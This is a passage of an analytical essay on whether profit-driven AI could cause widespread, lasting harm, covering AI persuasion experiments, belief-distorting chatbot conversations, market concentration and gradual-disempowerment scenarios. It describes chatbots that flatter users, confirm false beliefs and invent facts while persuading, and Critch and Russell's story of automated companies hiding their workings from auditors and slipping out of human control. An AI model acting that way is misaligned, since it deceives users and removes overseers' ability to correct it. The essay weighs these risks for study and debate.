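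The figure for the largest 1,000 companies also rests on a small sample. The researchers studied all of the top 100 and a random 100 of the other 900, and counted each of those random 100 nine times. The result implies that about 35 of the random 100 acknowledged a risk. The true share of the 1,000 that stayed silent could plausibly be between 54 and 70 per cent. Most of the companies are users of AI, such as banks, retailers and manufacturers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear, because neither had listed its shares when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025.

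The kinds of risk that companies acknowledge are better evidence about premise 4 than the totals are. Among the 100 largest companies, 41 mentioned discrimination and 35 mentioned weapons and cyberattacks. Six mentioned overreliance on AI, four mentioned a loss of human agency, and none mentioned competition that leads developers to neglect safety. A separate panel of 272 experts had rated that competition among the most severe risks. The researchers found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

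Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, so a single company changes these percentages by about eight points. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. That fits the pattern, but a company may also leave out a danger because mentioning it would invite lawsuits. Acknowledging a risk can also prove little, since Anthropic described possible threats to humanity in its 93 pages of risk factors, in a document meant to raise money for building more powerful AI.

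Disclosure can still change what companies do if they all have to report in the same way. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors when they were required to publish them. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small common set of AI risks, plus those most relevant to their industry and their role in developing or using AI, and link each risk to the measures against it. Emissions are easier to report than a loss of judgement or agency, because a company can measure its fuel use. A similar rule for chatbots would need an agreed measure of what the product does to its users, which would give companies a new proxy to optimise.

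## How far such systems will shape society

Premise 5 is that AI built for profit reaches enough of life for its effects to add up across society. Reach matters because a harm that takes five years to correct is much more serious if a billion people use the product than if a thousand do. The EU's AI Act similarly defines a systemic risk partly by a model's reach. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopted that definition for a review of 86 academic works. It concluded that such risks tend to accumulate rather than arrive as sudden events, though it did not judge how plausible each risk was.

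How far these systems shape society depends on how many people use them, which decisions they use them for, how strongly each use affects them, whether the effects point the same way, and how long they last. These factors multiply, so a low value for one can keep the total effect small. Suppose a fifth of voters discuss a ballot question with a chatbot, and each conversation moves the voter 10 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. If every conversation pushes the same way, average opinion moves by 2 points. If 60 per cent push one way and 40 per cent the other, it moves by 0.4 points. If only a seventh of that shift remains on polling day, it is less than 0.06 points.

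### Users and uses

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025 and more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, about one in seven people alive. Someone who asks it for one recipe in a week counts the same as someone who talks to it for three hours every evening. Recommender systems reach even more people. Meta said in late 2025 that more than 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps each day.

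*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, classified a large sample of messages. In July 2025, ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. About 70 per cent of the messages were unrelated to work. Nearly four in five were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, while 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. That 1.9 per cent amounts to more than 340 million messages a week on the kind of topic where Sharma and colleagues found the highest rate of conversations that could mislead Claude's users.

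Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only about a third said it had begun to spread AI across the whole organisation. Around the same time, about 18 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Many of McKinsey's respondents work for large companies, whereas the Census Bureau also surveys restaurants and small shops. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), projects stall because companies add AI to existing work without deciding who is responsible for its mistakes.

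A firm's decision to use AI also affects people who have never used a chatbot. One bank's lending software can assess a million applicants, none of whom chose it. For such decisions, the number of people each system assesses would be a better measure of reach than the number of users.

### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI persuasion against skilled people. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The AIs were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

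The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the proposals they expected to argue best. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
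| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. A coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

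The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all groups the number of claims closely predicted persuasion.

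The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). El and Zou's simulated shoppers could not check a sales pitch, and these results suggest that real people often do not check one either. If so, a company that trained a model only to persuade would get little warning from its audience when the model started to invent facts.

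In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers were recruited from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. They raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on another subject.

These experiments show how well a commercial model can persuade people when its operator wants it to, but they do not measure its effect on people who ask it ordinary questions. The participants had consented and were paid, and their human partners were strangers typing messages, so the results may not extend to conversations with a trusted friend or a canvasser on the doorstep.

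The AI's lead over the best human persuaders was also small compared with the difference in scale. The median canvasser in the third experiment had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. If every weekly user of ChatGPT started one conversation a week, the service would handle 10,000 in about five seconds.

### What remains months later

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The conversations also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

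A single conversation, even an unusually persuasive one, therefore has only a slight lasting effect on opinion. But people return to chatbots week after week, and no one knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose a weekly conversation moves someone's opinion half a point in the same direction each time, and each effect fades at a steady rate that leaves 15 per cent of it after ten months. The combined effect would build up to nearly 12 points. This assumes that the fortieth conversation works as well as the first, which may be wrong, since people can tire of an argument or learn to discount its source.

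The effects of an action can also outlast the opinion behind it. A vote still counts after the voter changes her mind. Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions can compound in this way, because someone who acts on a false belief then lives with the results. For example, a man might divorce his wife over a suspicion that a chatbot confirmed, and remain divorced after he no longer believes it.

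### A million conversations a week

Even a low rate of harmful conversations gives an alarming total when there are many users. If 1.2 billion people each had one conversation a week, and 1 in 1,000 of those conversations were severely distorting, there would be 1.2 million such conversations a week.

This is an illustration, not an estimate. The rate is a rounded upper bound from Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, another company's product with different users. It also measures only the potential for harm: a chatbot may confirm a delusion to someone who shrugs and closes the window. The total changes a good deal with the assumptions:

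| Conversations per user per week | Rate | What the rate describes | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Rounded upper bound on severe potential | 1.2 million |
| 1 | 0.076% | Severe potential to distort beliefs, as measured on Claude | 912,000 |
| 1 | 0.048% | Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 576,000 |
| 4 | 0.048% | The same signs, with heavier use | 2.3 million |

The last row may be closest to how people use ChatGPT, since 26 messages a week would make about four conversations of six or seven messages. But 2.3 million conversations could involve far fewer people, because someone who believes her neighbours are watching her may bring it up every day. Sharma and colleagues similarly estimated that an imagined chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. They also found signs of severe vulnerability,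 such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, which would make about 300,000 a day.

Even a reliable total would not settle premise 5, because the effect on society depends on what misled people come to believe. Misleading a million people could harm them only in their private lives, or it could change how a country is governed.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose each of a country's 50 million voters has one conversation with a chatbot about a referendum, and 1 in 1,000 of these conversations misleads an undecided person into voting yes or no, for a total of 50,000 votes. If each error is as likely to favour yes as no, the errors largely cancel, and the typical effect on the margin is the square root of 50,000, or about 224 votes. If every error favours yes, the margin moves by 50,000. If 52 per cent of the errors favour yes and 48 per cent favour no, the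 lean is too slight to detect by reading a few transcripts, but it moves the margin by 2,000 votes, about nine times the typical effect of unbiased errors.

When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the subject was most often what another person thought or felt. One user might become surer that her sister is jealous, and another that his manager is plotting against him. These errors do not favour any one party or product, but they all make users more certain that they are right. In Cheng and colleagues' trials, replies that took the user's side made people less willing to repair a relationship. Such errors can therefore have no net effect on an election and still lead fewer people across a society to apologise.

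Beliefs are more likely to shift in one direction if most people get their answers from a few companies. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. American competition authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, and they call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 2,770. In the consumer market, ChatGPT's main rivals belong to Google and Meta, which already run some of the world's largest recommender systems.

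Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying AI models for profit could give one side of a public debate an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This could happen even if both sides had equal access to the best models.

Having more companies would help less if their models made the same mistakes, and there is evidence that they often do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar uniformity in creative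 work. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver.

A formula combines the two problems. If each company's assistant leans to one side or the other on some question, and the leans are typically the same size, then the market's typical lean, as a fraction of a single assistant's, is √(H + ρ(1 − H)). Here H is the sum of the squared market shares, written as fractions, and ρ is the correlation between the assistants' leans, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

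| Market | Unrelated leans (ρ = 0) | Partly shared leans (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten companies of equal size | 32% | 74% |
| One company with 70 per cent, nine sharing the rest equally | 71% | 87% |

Ten companies of equal size whose AI systems share some biases would skew public opinion about as much as a market where one company dominates and each company's system has unrelated biases. Breaking up a dominant company would do little to reduce a bias that its rivals' systems had all learned from the same websites.

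Whether commercial pressure gives AI systems the same biases depends on what the companies sell. If one assistant favours the shops that pay it and a rival favours other shops, the effects partly cancel. But every company that depends on repeat customers has a similar reason to keep users coming back and to tell them what they like to hear. The weakest part of the case for premise 5 is that the evidence on similarity comes from test questions and metaphors, which cannot show how strongly these commercial biases are correlated.

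### The case that adoption is slow

The best-known argument against rapid, sweeping effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and expect AI to transform society too. But they claim the transformation will take decades and leave people many opportunities to steer it.

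Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises a four-stage account of how AI moves from the laboratory into society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt them, and organisations and laws change to use them well. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Hospitals, for example, have tried AI that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but Prospect reports that such systems often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because roads produce so many unusual situations.

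Narayanan and Kapoor say that many observers confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how much they use it and for what. In a September 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after the first release. They also cite a survey in which 12 per cent of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite 2024 figures showing that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

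They also argue that institutions limit the damage. A doctor who let a chatbot decide on treatment could be sued for malpractice and lose her licence. If similar safeguards hold in courts, banks and schools, AI's influence on the most important decisions will grow slowly enough for people to notice mistakes. This would weaken premise 5 and, by allowing more time for correction, premise 4.

The argument is strongest where an organisation has to change before AI can do much, and weaker for chatbots and feeds, which reach people directly. A lonely teenager can start using a companion app in a minute. In a May 2026 post in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar concession about criminals, who do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In a September 2025 post, they also acknowledge that AI companions, and some of the harm from flattering chatbots, took most observers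 by surprise, but they note that the manipulation of elections by AI, which many people had predicted, had not materialised.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments do not refute this, because people lose nothing by agreeing with a policy and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. But the results do count against one reason for the prediction, which was that human limitations rarely matter enough for AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess. In text conversations, AI was more persuasive largely because people type slowly.

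### The pace since 2024

Critics of the view that AI will spread slowly point to its adoption so far. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* says AI has spread faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this figure is popularly compared with those for social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and that two months is too short for people to change how they work.

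Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers seldom keep paying for something they do not use. A reader of AI as Normal Technology makes this point in a comment that accepts much of the criticism of user counts. The evidence has grown stronger since then, as Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 86 times its revenue in all of 2024. However, revenue measures how much customers buy, and much of what they buy from Anthropic is help with writing software. It does not show that judges, teachers or voters rely on AI to the same extent.

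The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that although AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* (November 2026) that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that it might not. Narayanan and Kapoor have always allowed for part of this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan writes that their framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. That exception matters more now that Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's account, is counting on recursive self-improvement.

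The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, thinks AI's capabilities are advancing very quickly but companies will need a long time to rebuild themselves around it. He thinks it is already very useful for writing code and is starting to be so in law and call centres. If he is right, premise 5 is already plausible for what people read, whom they confide in and how they judge their quarrels. It is less plausible for medicine or the courts, where how far AI replaces workers, and any loss of power that follows, will depend on how quickly organisations change.

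Present harms also need attention, even if AI spreads slowly. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against existing problems, such as misinformation and deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, with defences spread across society, but complain that the American federal government is too rigid to do it well.

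### AI that works for the user

One such defence could be AI that protects users from other AI. If one company's software can study a user's weaknesses, a rival could sell her software that helps stop them being exploited. It might warn her when a chatbot is prolonging a conversation she is trying to end, compare the chatbot's shopping advice with independent tests, or hide posts written to enrage her. The seller would profit from protecting her, so the profit motive would help reduce the harm.

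Parts of this already work. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension reordered people's X feeds without changing X's algorithm. Hackenburg and colleagues built an automatic system to count claims, which picked out each factual statement and checked it against the web. A personal assistant could do the same during a conversation and supply the scepticism that their participants lacked. It could also slow a persuasive chatbot down and shorten its messages. In the experiment, this removed the chatbot's advantage over people, though not its ability to persuade.

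AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, an effect that lasted at least two months. But their later work, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that language models can also talk people into such theories. The outcome depends on who instructs the model, so a protective tool is only as trustworthy as the company behind it. That company may come to depend on advertising, or discover that customers renew more often when the tool agrees with them. The tool will probably also use a model from one of the same few suppliers and share some of that model's blind spots.

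Tools that protect users from platforms also need access to those platforms. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its software from shopping on Amazon's website for customers. If platforms can block software that acts for users, they can block protective tools too. A law giving people the right to use such tools would make this defence much more credible.

People would also have to want protection. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are vulnerable to its manipulation. If 30 per cent of all users install a guard, but only 10 per cent of the vulnerable ones do because they trust the chatbot most, about 300 people will have the guard, including only 2 of the 20 who need it. A guard switched on by default on every phone would reach nearly all of them, but Apple and Google would then choose the guard.

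## Whether the harm could become permanent

Only premise 6, that dependence on the systems becomes hard to reverse, gives a reason to think the harm could be permanent. Without it, a billion people could use a harmful product for ten years and then give it up. Nobody can test this premise on a whole society in advance, so the case for it rests on stories, arguments about why institutions serve people at all, and comparisons with oil states and large corporations.

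Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI does 4 units of harm a year. Giving it up today, while people still remember how to work without it, would do 10 units of harm, and that figure doubles every five years as skills fade and older suppliers close. A society that looks ten years ahead would accept up to 40 units of harm from withdrawal, because keeping the AI would do that much over the same period. It would therefore be willing to withdraw at any time in the first ten years, but in year 15 withdrawal would do 80 units of harm, and the society would keep the AI. Even then, it could retrain people and rebuild the old suppliers while the AI was still running, and withdraw once that had become less harmful. The premise that the harm could become permanent therefore requires something that prevents people from organising this.

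### The Production Web

Critch and Russell imagine how this could happen in a story about the production web, a network of automated companies. The story begins with a "management assistant", software that studies a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and it spreads through almost every industry. One company then develops a version that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

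At first, goods get cheaper, life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on. Some companies insist on keeping people at the centre of their work, but they cannot match their rivals' prices. Meanwhile, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight begin to trade with automated factories that can build almost anything. Together they can keep operating without any input from companies outside their network.

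Each company's software has learned, by imitating human business leaders, to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Auditors find no readable records of how the companies make so much so cheaply, and even the boards cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people shut the web down and live through decades of hardship, possibly with famine. At worst, they go to war with the companies or die out before they can mount a defence.

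Critch and Russell break the story into four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it helps its users.
2. Competition pushes institutions to hand control to AI, because automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with other automated companies.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow down or stop, or by how much.
4. Once the automated companies can supply one another, neither production nor sales gives them a reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

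The beginning of the story is easy to believe, since a supplier with thousands of orders will favour a wholesaler whose software confirms an order in a second over one that needs two days for a manager's signature. Some customers will still pay for the signature, especially where mistakes are expensive. The failure to agree on a slowdown resembles the race between developers, in which each company loses by being careful alone.

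Step 4 has the least support. No group of companies today comes close to supplying itself without people, since even a data centre needs electricians and lorry drivers. A company without human customers would still have human owners, who have strong reason to stop it from poisoning their own drinking water. In the story, the owners fail to do this because the companies pursue goals that their software has picked up and keep records that nobody can read. The story therefore goes beyond the fear of AI that does what its owner wants, because it also involves a failure of direct alignment.

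Critch and Russell also compare the web to colonies that at first depended on a home country and later grew strong enough to revolt. But colonists had their own reasons to want independence, so the comparison supports the story only if automated companies would also come to act against the people who set them up.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they could not run without them. As AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative in one role after another, this reason weakens, even if no AI system seeks power and nobody plans the result. The argument does not depend on a closed loop of companies or a revolt.

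In the economy, employers have to pay wages to get output, and workers influence what other companies produce by spending those wages. If machines do the work, workers lose both their income and their part in business decisions. In culture, people write the songs, news and arguments that other people hear. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them, which has kept cultures within limits. AI could write, recommend and respond to most of this material without depending on anyone's health or good sense. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a ruler who mistreats them weakens himself. If AI companies supplied the taxes, and AI did the paperwork and operated the weapons, the ruler could ignore everyone else without weakening himself.

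Kulveit and his co-authors expect losses in one system to speed up losses in the others. When a country's workers lose their wages, its government relies more on taxes from AI companies and has more reason to write laws that suit them. Those laws let the companies replace more workers. The companies' products can also lead people to see the change as natural.

Critch and Russell illustrate such a loop with a smaller story, in which employers use a free algorithm to predict whether an applicant will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm, so they watch the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them. These arrests then count as evidence that the algorithm was right. One group of people loses its income and legal security, although nobody set out to harm it.

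*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and his co-authors, and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people who expect to lose their jobs or their say will organise, vote, fight or refuse to use the technology, others will organise against them, and countries will take different paths. He compares the effect of such expectations to a bank run, where customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail.

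A toy model shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each of the three systems, and automation removes 2 points a year from each. Each year, people also lose influence in each system equal to a tenth of their average loss so far in the other two. They regain some influence by resisting.

| Yearly loss from automation | What resistance wins back each year | Result |
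|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Nothing | People lose all influence within 19 years |
| 2 points | 15 per cent of the loss so far | The loss levels off at 40 points |
| 2 points | 30 per cent of the loss so far, multiplied by the share of influence people still have | The loss levels off at about 12 points, unless a crisis pushes it past 54 |
| 4 points | As in the row above | People lose all influence in a little under 60 years |

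The last two rows account for people needing influence to resist. A strike works because the employer loses output, so it doesn't work for workers whom nobody needs. The third row illustrates premise 6: a society that has lost 40 points recovers most of them, while one that has lost 60 goes on to lose everything. When the pace of automation doubles, society no longer settles at a safe level, because the losses always exceed what resistance can recover.

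The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values. Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, which is a serious criticism of the scenarios as forecasts. But he does not claim that resistance will succeed. A government that feared unrest might hand more of its policing to AI, so conflict could make the point of no return arrive sooner.

### The intelligence curse

Drago makes a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do most or all human work, resembles coal or oil more than the plough, the steam engine or the computer. A plough makes a farmhand more productive, so his employer has a reason to keep him fed and trained, but an oil well makes money for whoever controls it even if the people nearby are doing badly. Developing AGI would also take very rich organisations, and only a few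 of them would control it.

Drago and Rudolf Laine later expanded the essay into a series, also titled The Intelligence Curse. They compare a society that runs on AI to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and depends little on its citizens' work. Governments and companies that earn their money from AI would get no return from schools, salaries or unemployment benefits, and so would stop paying for them.

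Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a girl's education. If this raises the taxes she pays over her working life by $150,000, even a selfish government will pay for it. If AI keeps her wages so low that she pays only $20,000 more, the government loses $80,000. It will then educate her only if voters insist or the people in charge care about her. This incentive matters because personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue in rich countries.

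The claim is about incentives, which other forces can outweigh. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that powerful people would not necessarily stop caring about everyone else, but would lose an economic reason to care. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, argues that if talent and hard work no longer bring anyone wealth or influence, outsiders can no longer rise and challenge the people in charge. This matters for premise 6 because corrections often begin with outsiders.

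The record of oil states gives the argument mixed support. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe a large body of research which claims that oil makes a state more likely to have an autocratic government, a weak bureaucracy, civil war and slow growth. But countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways that have nothing to do with oil. When researchers compare each country with its own past, the connection between oil and autocracy can disappear.

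Norway is the usual counterexample. According to Listhaug's *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (2005), the country brought its oil under political control by involving the state heavily in production and setting taxes that guaranteed the government a large income. Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad call the history messy in their study of Norway's national oil company, published by the Stanford energy programme PESD, but the government was able to rein in the company at a few important moments.

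Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that depends little on most people's work. Many of the countries now developing AI also have strong institutions. But Norway still needed nurses, teachers and soldiers after it found oil, and most Norwegians kept working and paying tax. AGI would bring in money while also removing the need for workers, which no oil state has experienced.

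Oil states also show that people can lose control without becoming poor. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs but little say in government. An AI state could do the same, leaving its citizens, like the retired man with his assistant, with much of their welfare but without the agency to change course.

### Owners and taxes

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique posted on the AI Alignment Forum, grants that people may stop earning wages but points out that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied machines could push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. Governments could also tax the machines' income at more than 50 per cent. The author therefore expects power to concentrate in the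 hands of a few people, but humanity as a whole to keep control.

A simple economy illustrates both the danger and the remedy. Its total income is 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital. The richest tenth of households receive 15 of the wages and 30 of the capital income. AI then doubles total income to 200 and eliminates wages, while ownership of capital stays the same.

| Situation | Richest tenth | Everyone else |
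|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 45 | 55 |
| After AI, without a tax | 150 | 50 |
| After AI, with a 30 per cent tax shared equally | 111 | 89 |

Without a tax, nine in ten households are slightly poorer than before, even though the economy is twice as rich. A fairly ordinary tax rate makes them over 60 per cent better off than before. Mass poverty would therefore be a political failure, since the country could easily afford to prevent it. But most households would depend on the tax, and could no longer threaten to stop working if the government abolished it.

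*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax the tokens that AI systems process, and that they start before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. A later government could still repeal the tax, but it would have to openly take away an income that citizens were receiving and end a routine that officials were following.

Defenders of Kulveit's argument reply that ownership can stop giving people real power. People who live on shares or public payments depend on the state more than workers do, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn. Ordinary people may also be unable to buy into the companies that gain most. Until November 2026, for example, they could not buy Anthropic's shares on a stock exchange. Defenders also mention the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he can neither set nor spend them.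 Human owners might similarly remain owners in name while AI systems acting for the company or the ministry made the decisions.

The example of the king also supports the opposing view. Parliament took power from the monarchy partly by fighting a civil war, executing Charles I and driving out James II. Those who lost power knew what was happening and resisted. If owners were losing power over AI in the same way, they would see the danger coming and could act, unless their own systems hid it from them.

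*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the leading countries and AI companies could reach an agreement, because there are only a few of them and their heads deal with one another repeatedly. If AI does what its operators want, they could also ask it for an honest warning. The paper puts the chance that all humans lose control, even with alignment solved, at about a tenth of the chance of either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one person's guess, made after a couple of days' work on notes he calls very rough.

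For premise 6, however, it makes little difference whether everyone loses control or a few hundred people keep it. Society cannot correct a harm if the only people able to stop it are those who profit from it. A concentration of power among humans would therefore satisfy the strong conclusion if it lasted. Past elites have often lost power when heirs quarrelled or armies changed sides, but an elite with obedient AI soldiers would have less reason to fear that its army would turn against it.

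AI systems could also hold wealth themselves if the law allowed it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AI as a way to make AI agents liable for harm. It answers the objection that this would hasten disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation must go somewhere, and that people at least have some experience in aligning AI systems. For other kinds of disempowerment, it proposes political remedies. This is a fair defence of the legal proposal, but those remedies depend on voters and governments whose influence is in doubt.

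### Customers and workers

Companies also need buyers. If most people lost their wages to AI, households would spend less and sales would fall. Falling sales could slow automation, because companies with unsold goods have little reason to expand, or speed it up, because companies would look for ways to cut their wage bills.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models an economy in which each task is done either by AI or by a human worker. AI's output is its capability, A, and the worker's output is her skill multiplied by people's relative advantage at that task. A grows exponentially, but nothing drives similar growth in the worker's output. If A started at a quarter of her output and grew at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year, it would overtake her output in about four and a half years.

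The model protects human work by assuming a ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can ever do. The remaining tasks need physical skill, social and emotional judgement or new ideas, or are reserved for people by law. The mathematics allows a ceiling of 100 per cent, so this protection is an assumption. Countries can also choose some of it. A country that required human judges, or a named person responsible for every loan refusal, would keep some people employed and some decisions in human hands, but its services would be slower or more expensive.

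Companies' need for customers protects people less than it first appears to. Automated companies can buy from one another, as in the Production Web, and rich owners' spending on data centres, rockets or estates can replace what households used to spend on food and clothes. A sudden loss of wages would probably cause a painful slump, but an automated economy would not necessarily need most people as customers forever.

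Critics of gradual disempowerment add that a slow process leaves time to respond. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of how firms combine people and machines, shows that the process might not stay slow. Under some conditions, firms gradually reduce the human share of their work, and employment changes smoothly. But in an industry already split between all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can put every all-human firm out of business. If people can make a part for $10 and the machines' cost falls from $10.10 to $9.90, all-human firms lose their customers at about the same time. Unemployment could therefore rise slowly for years and then jump.

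The evidence so far shows little of this. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that labour-market data do not support the claim that human work is disappearing. It describes work as shifting towards supervision, judgement, accountability and the power to overrule a machine. These roles matter most for premise 6, because someone who supervises a system can still stop it. The finding is weak evidence of what will happen once AI supervises better than people do. Supervisors also have little control if they approve a thousand decisions an hour.

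### Whether AI could help people keep control

AI might also make citizens stronger. A person with a capable, honest assistant could follow a planning dispute, check a minister's figures and find others who share her complaint in an evening. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that many problems of oversight would shrink if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. It also predicts that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, that people who use it well will flourish, and that the next generation will copy the second group.

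He even questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that a well-aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. If so, a society that refused to delegate would be making a mistake. This argument is persuasive about welfare, but delegation is safe for agency only if people can take back control of the decisions, which again depends on premise 6.

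The main difficulty is that customers may prefer an assistant that agrees with them, which also limits tools that guard users against other AI. People correct such choices after a visible failure only if it comes soon enough and they can connect it to its cause.

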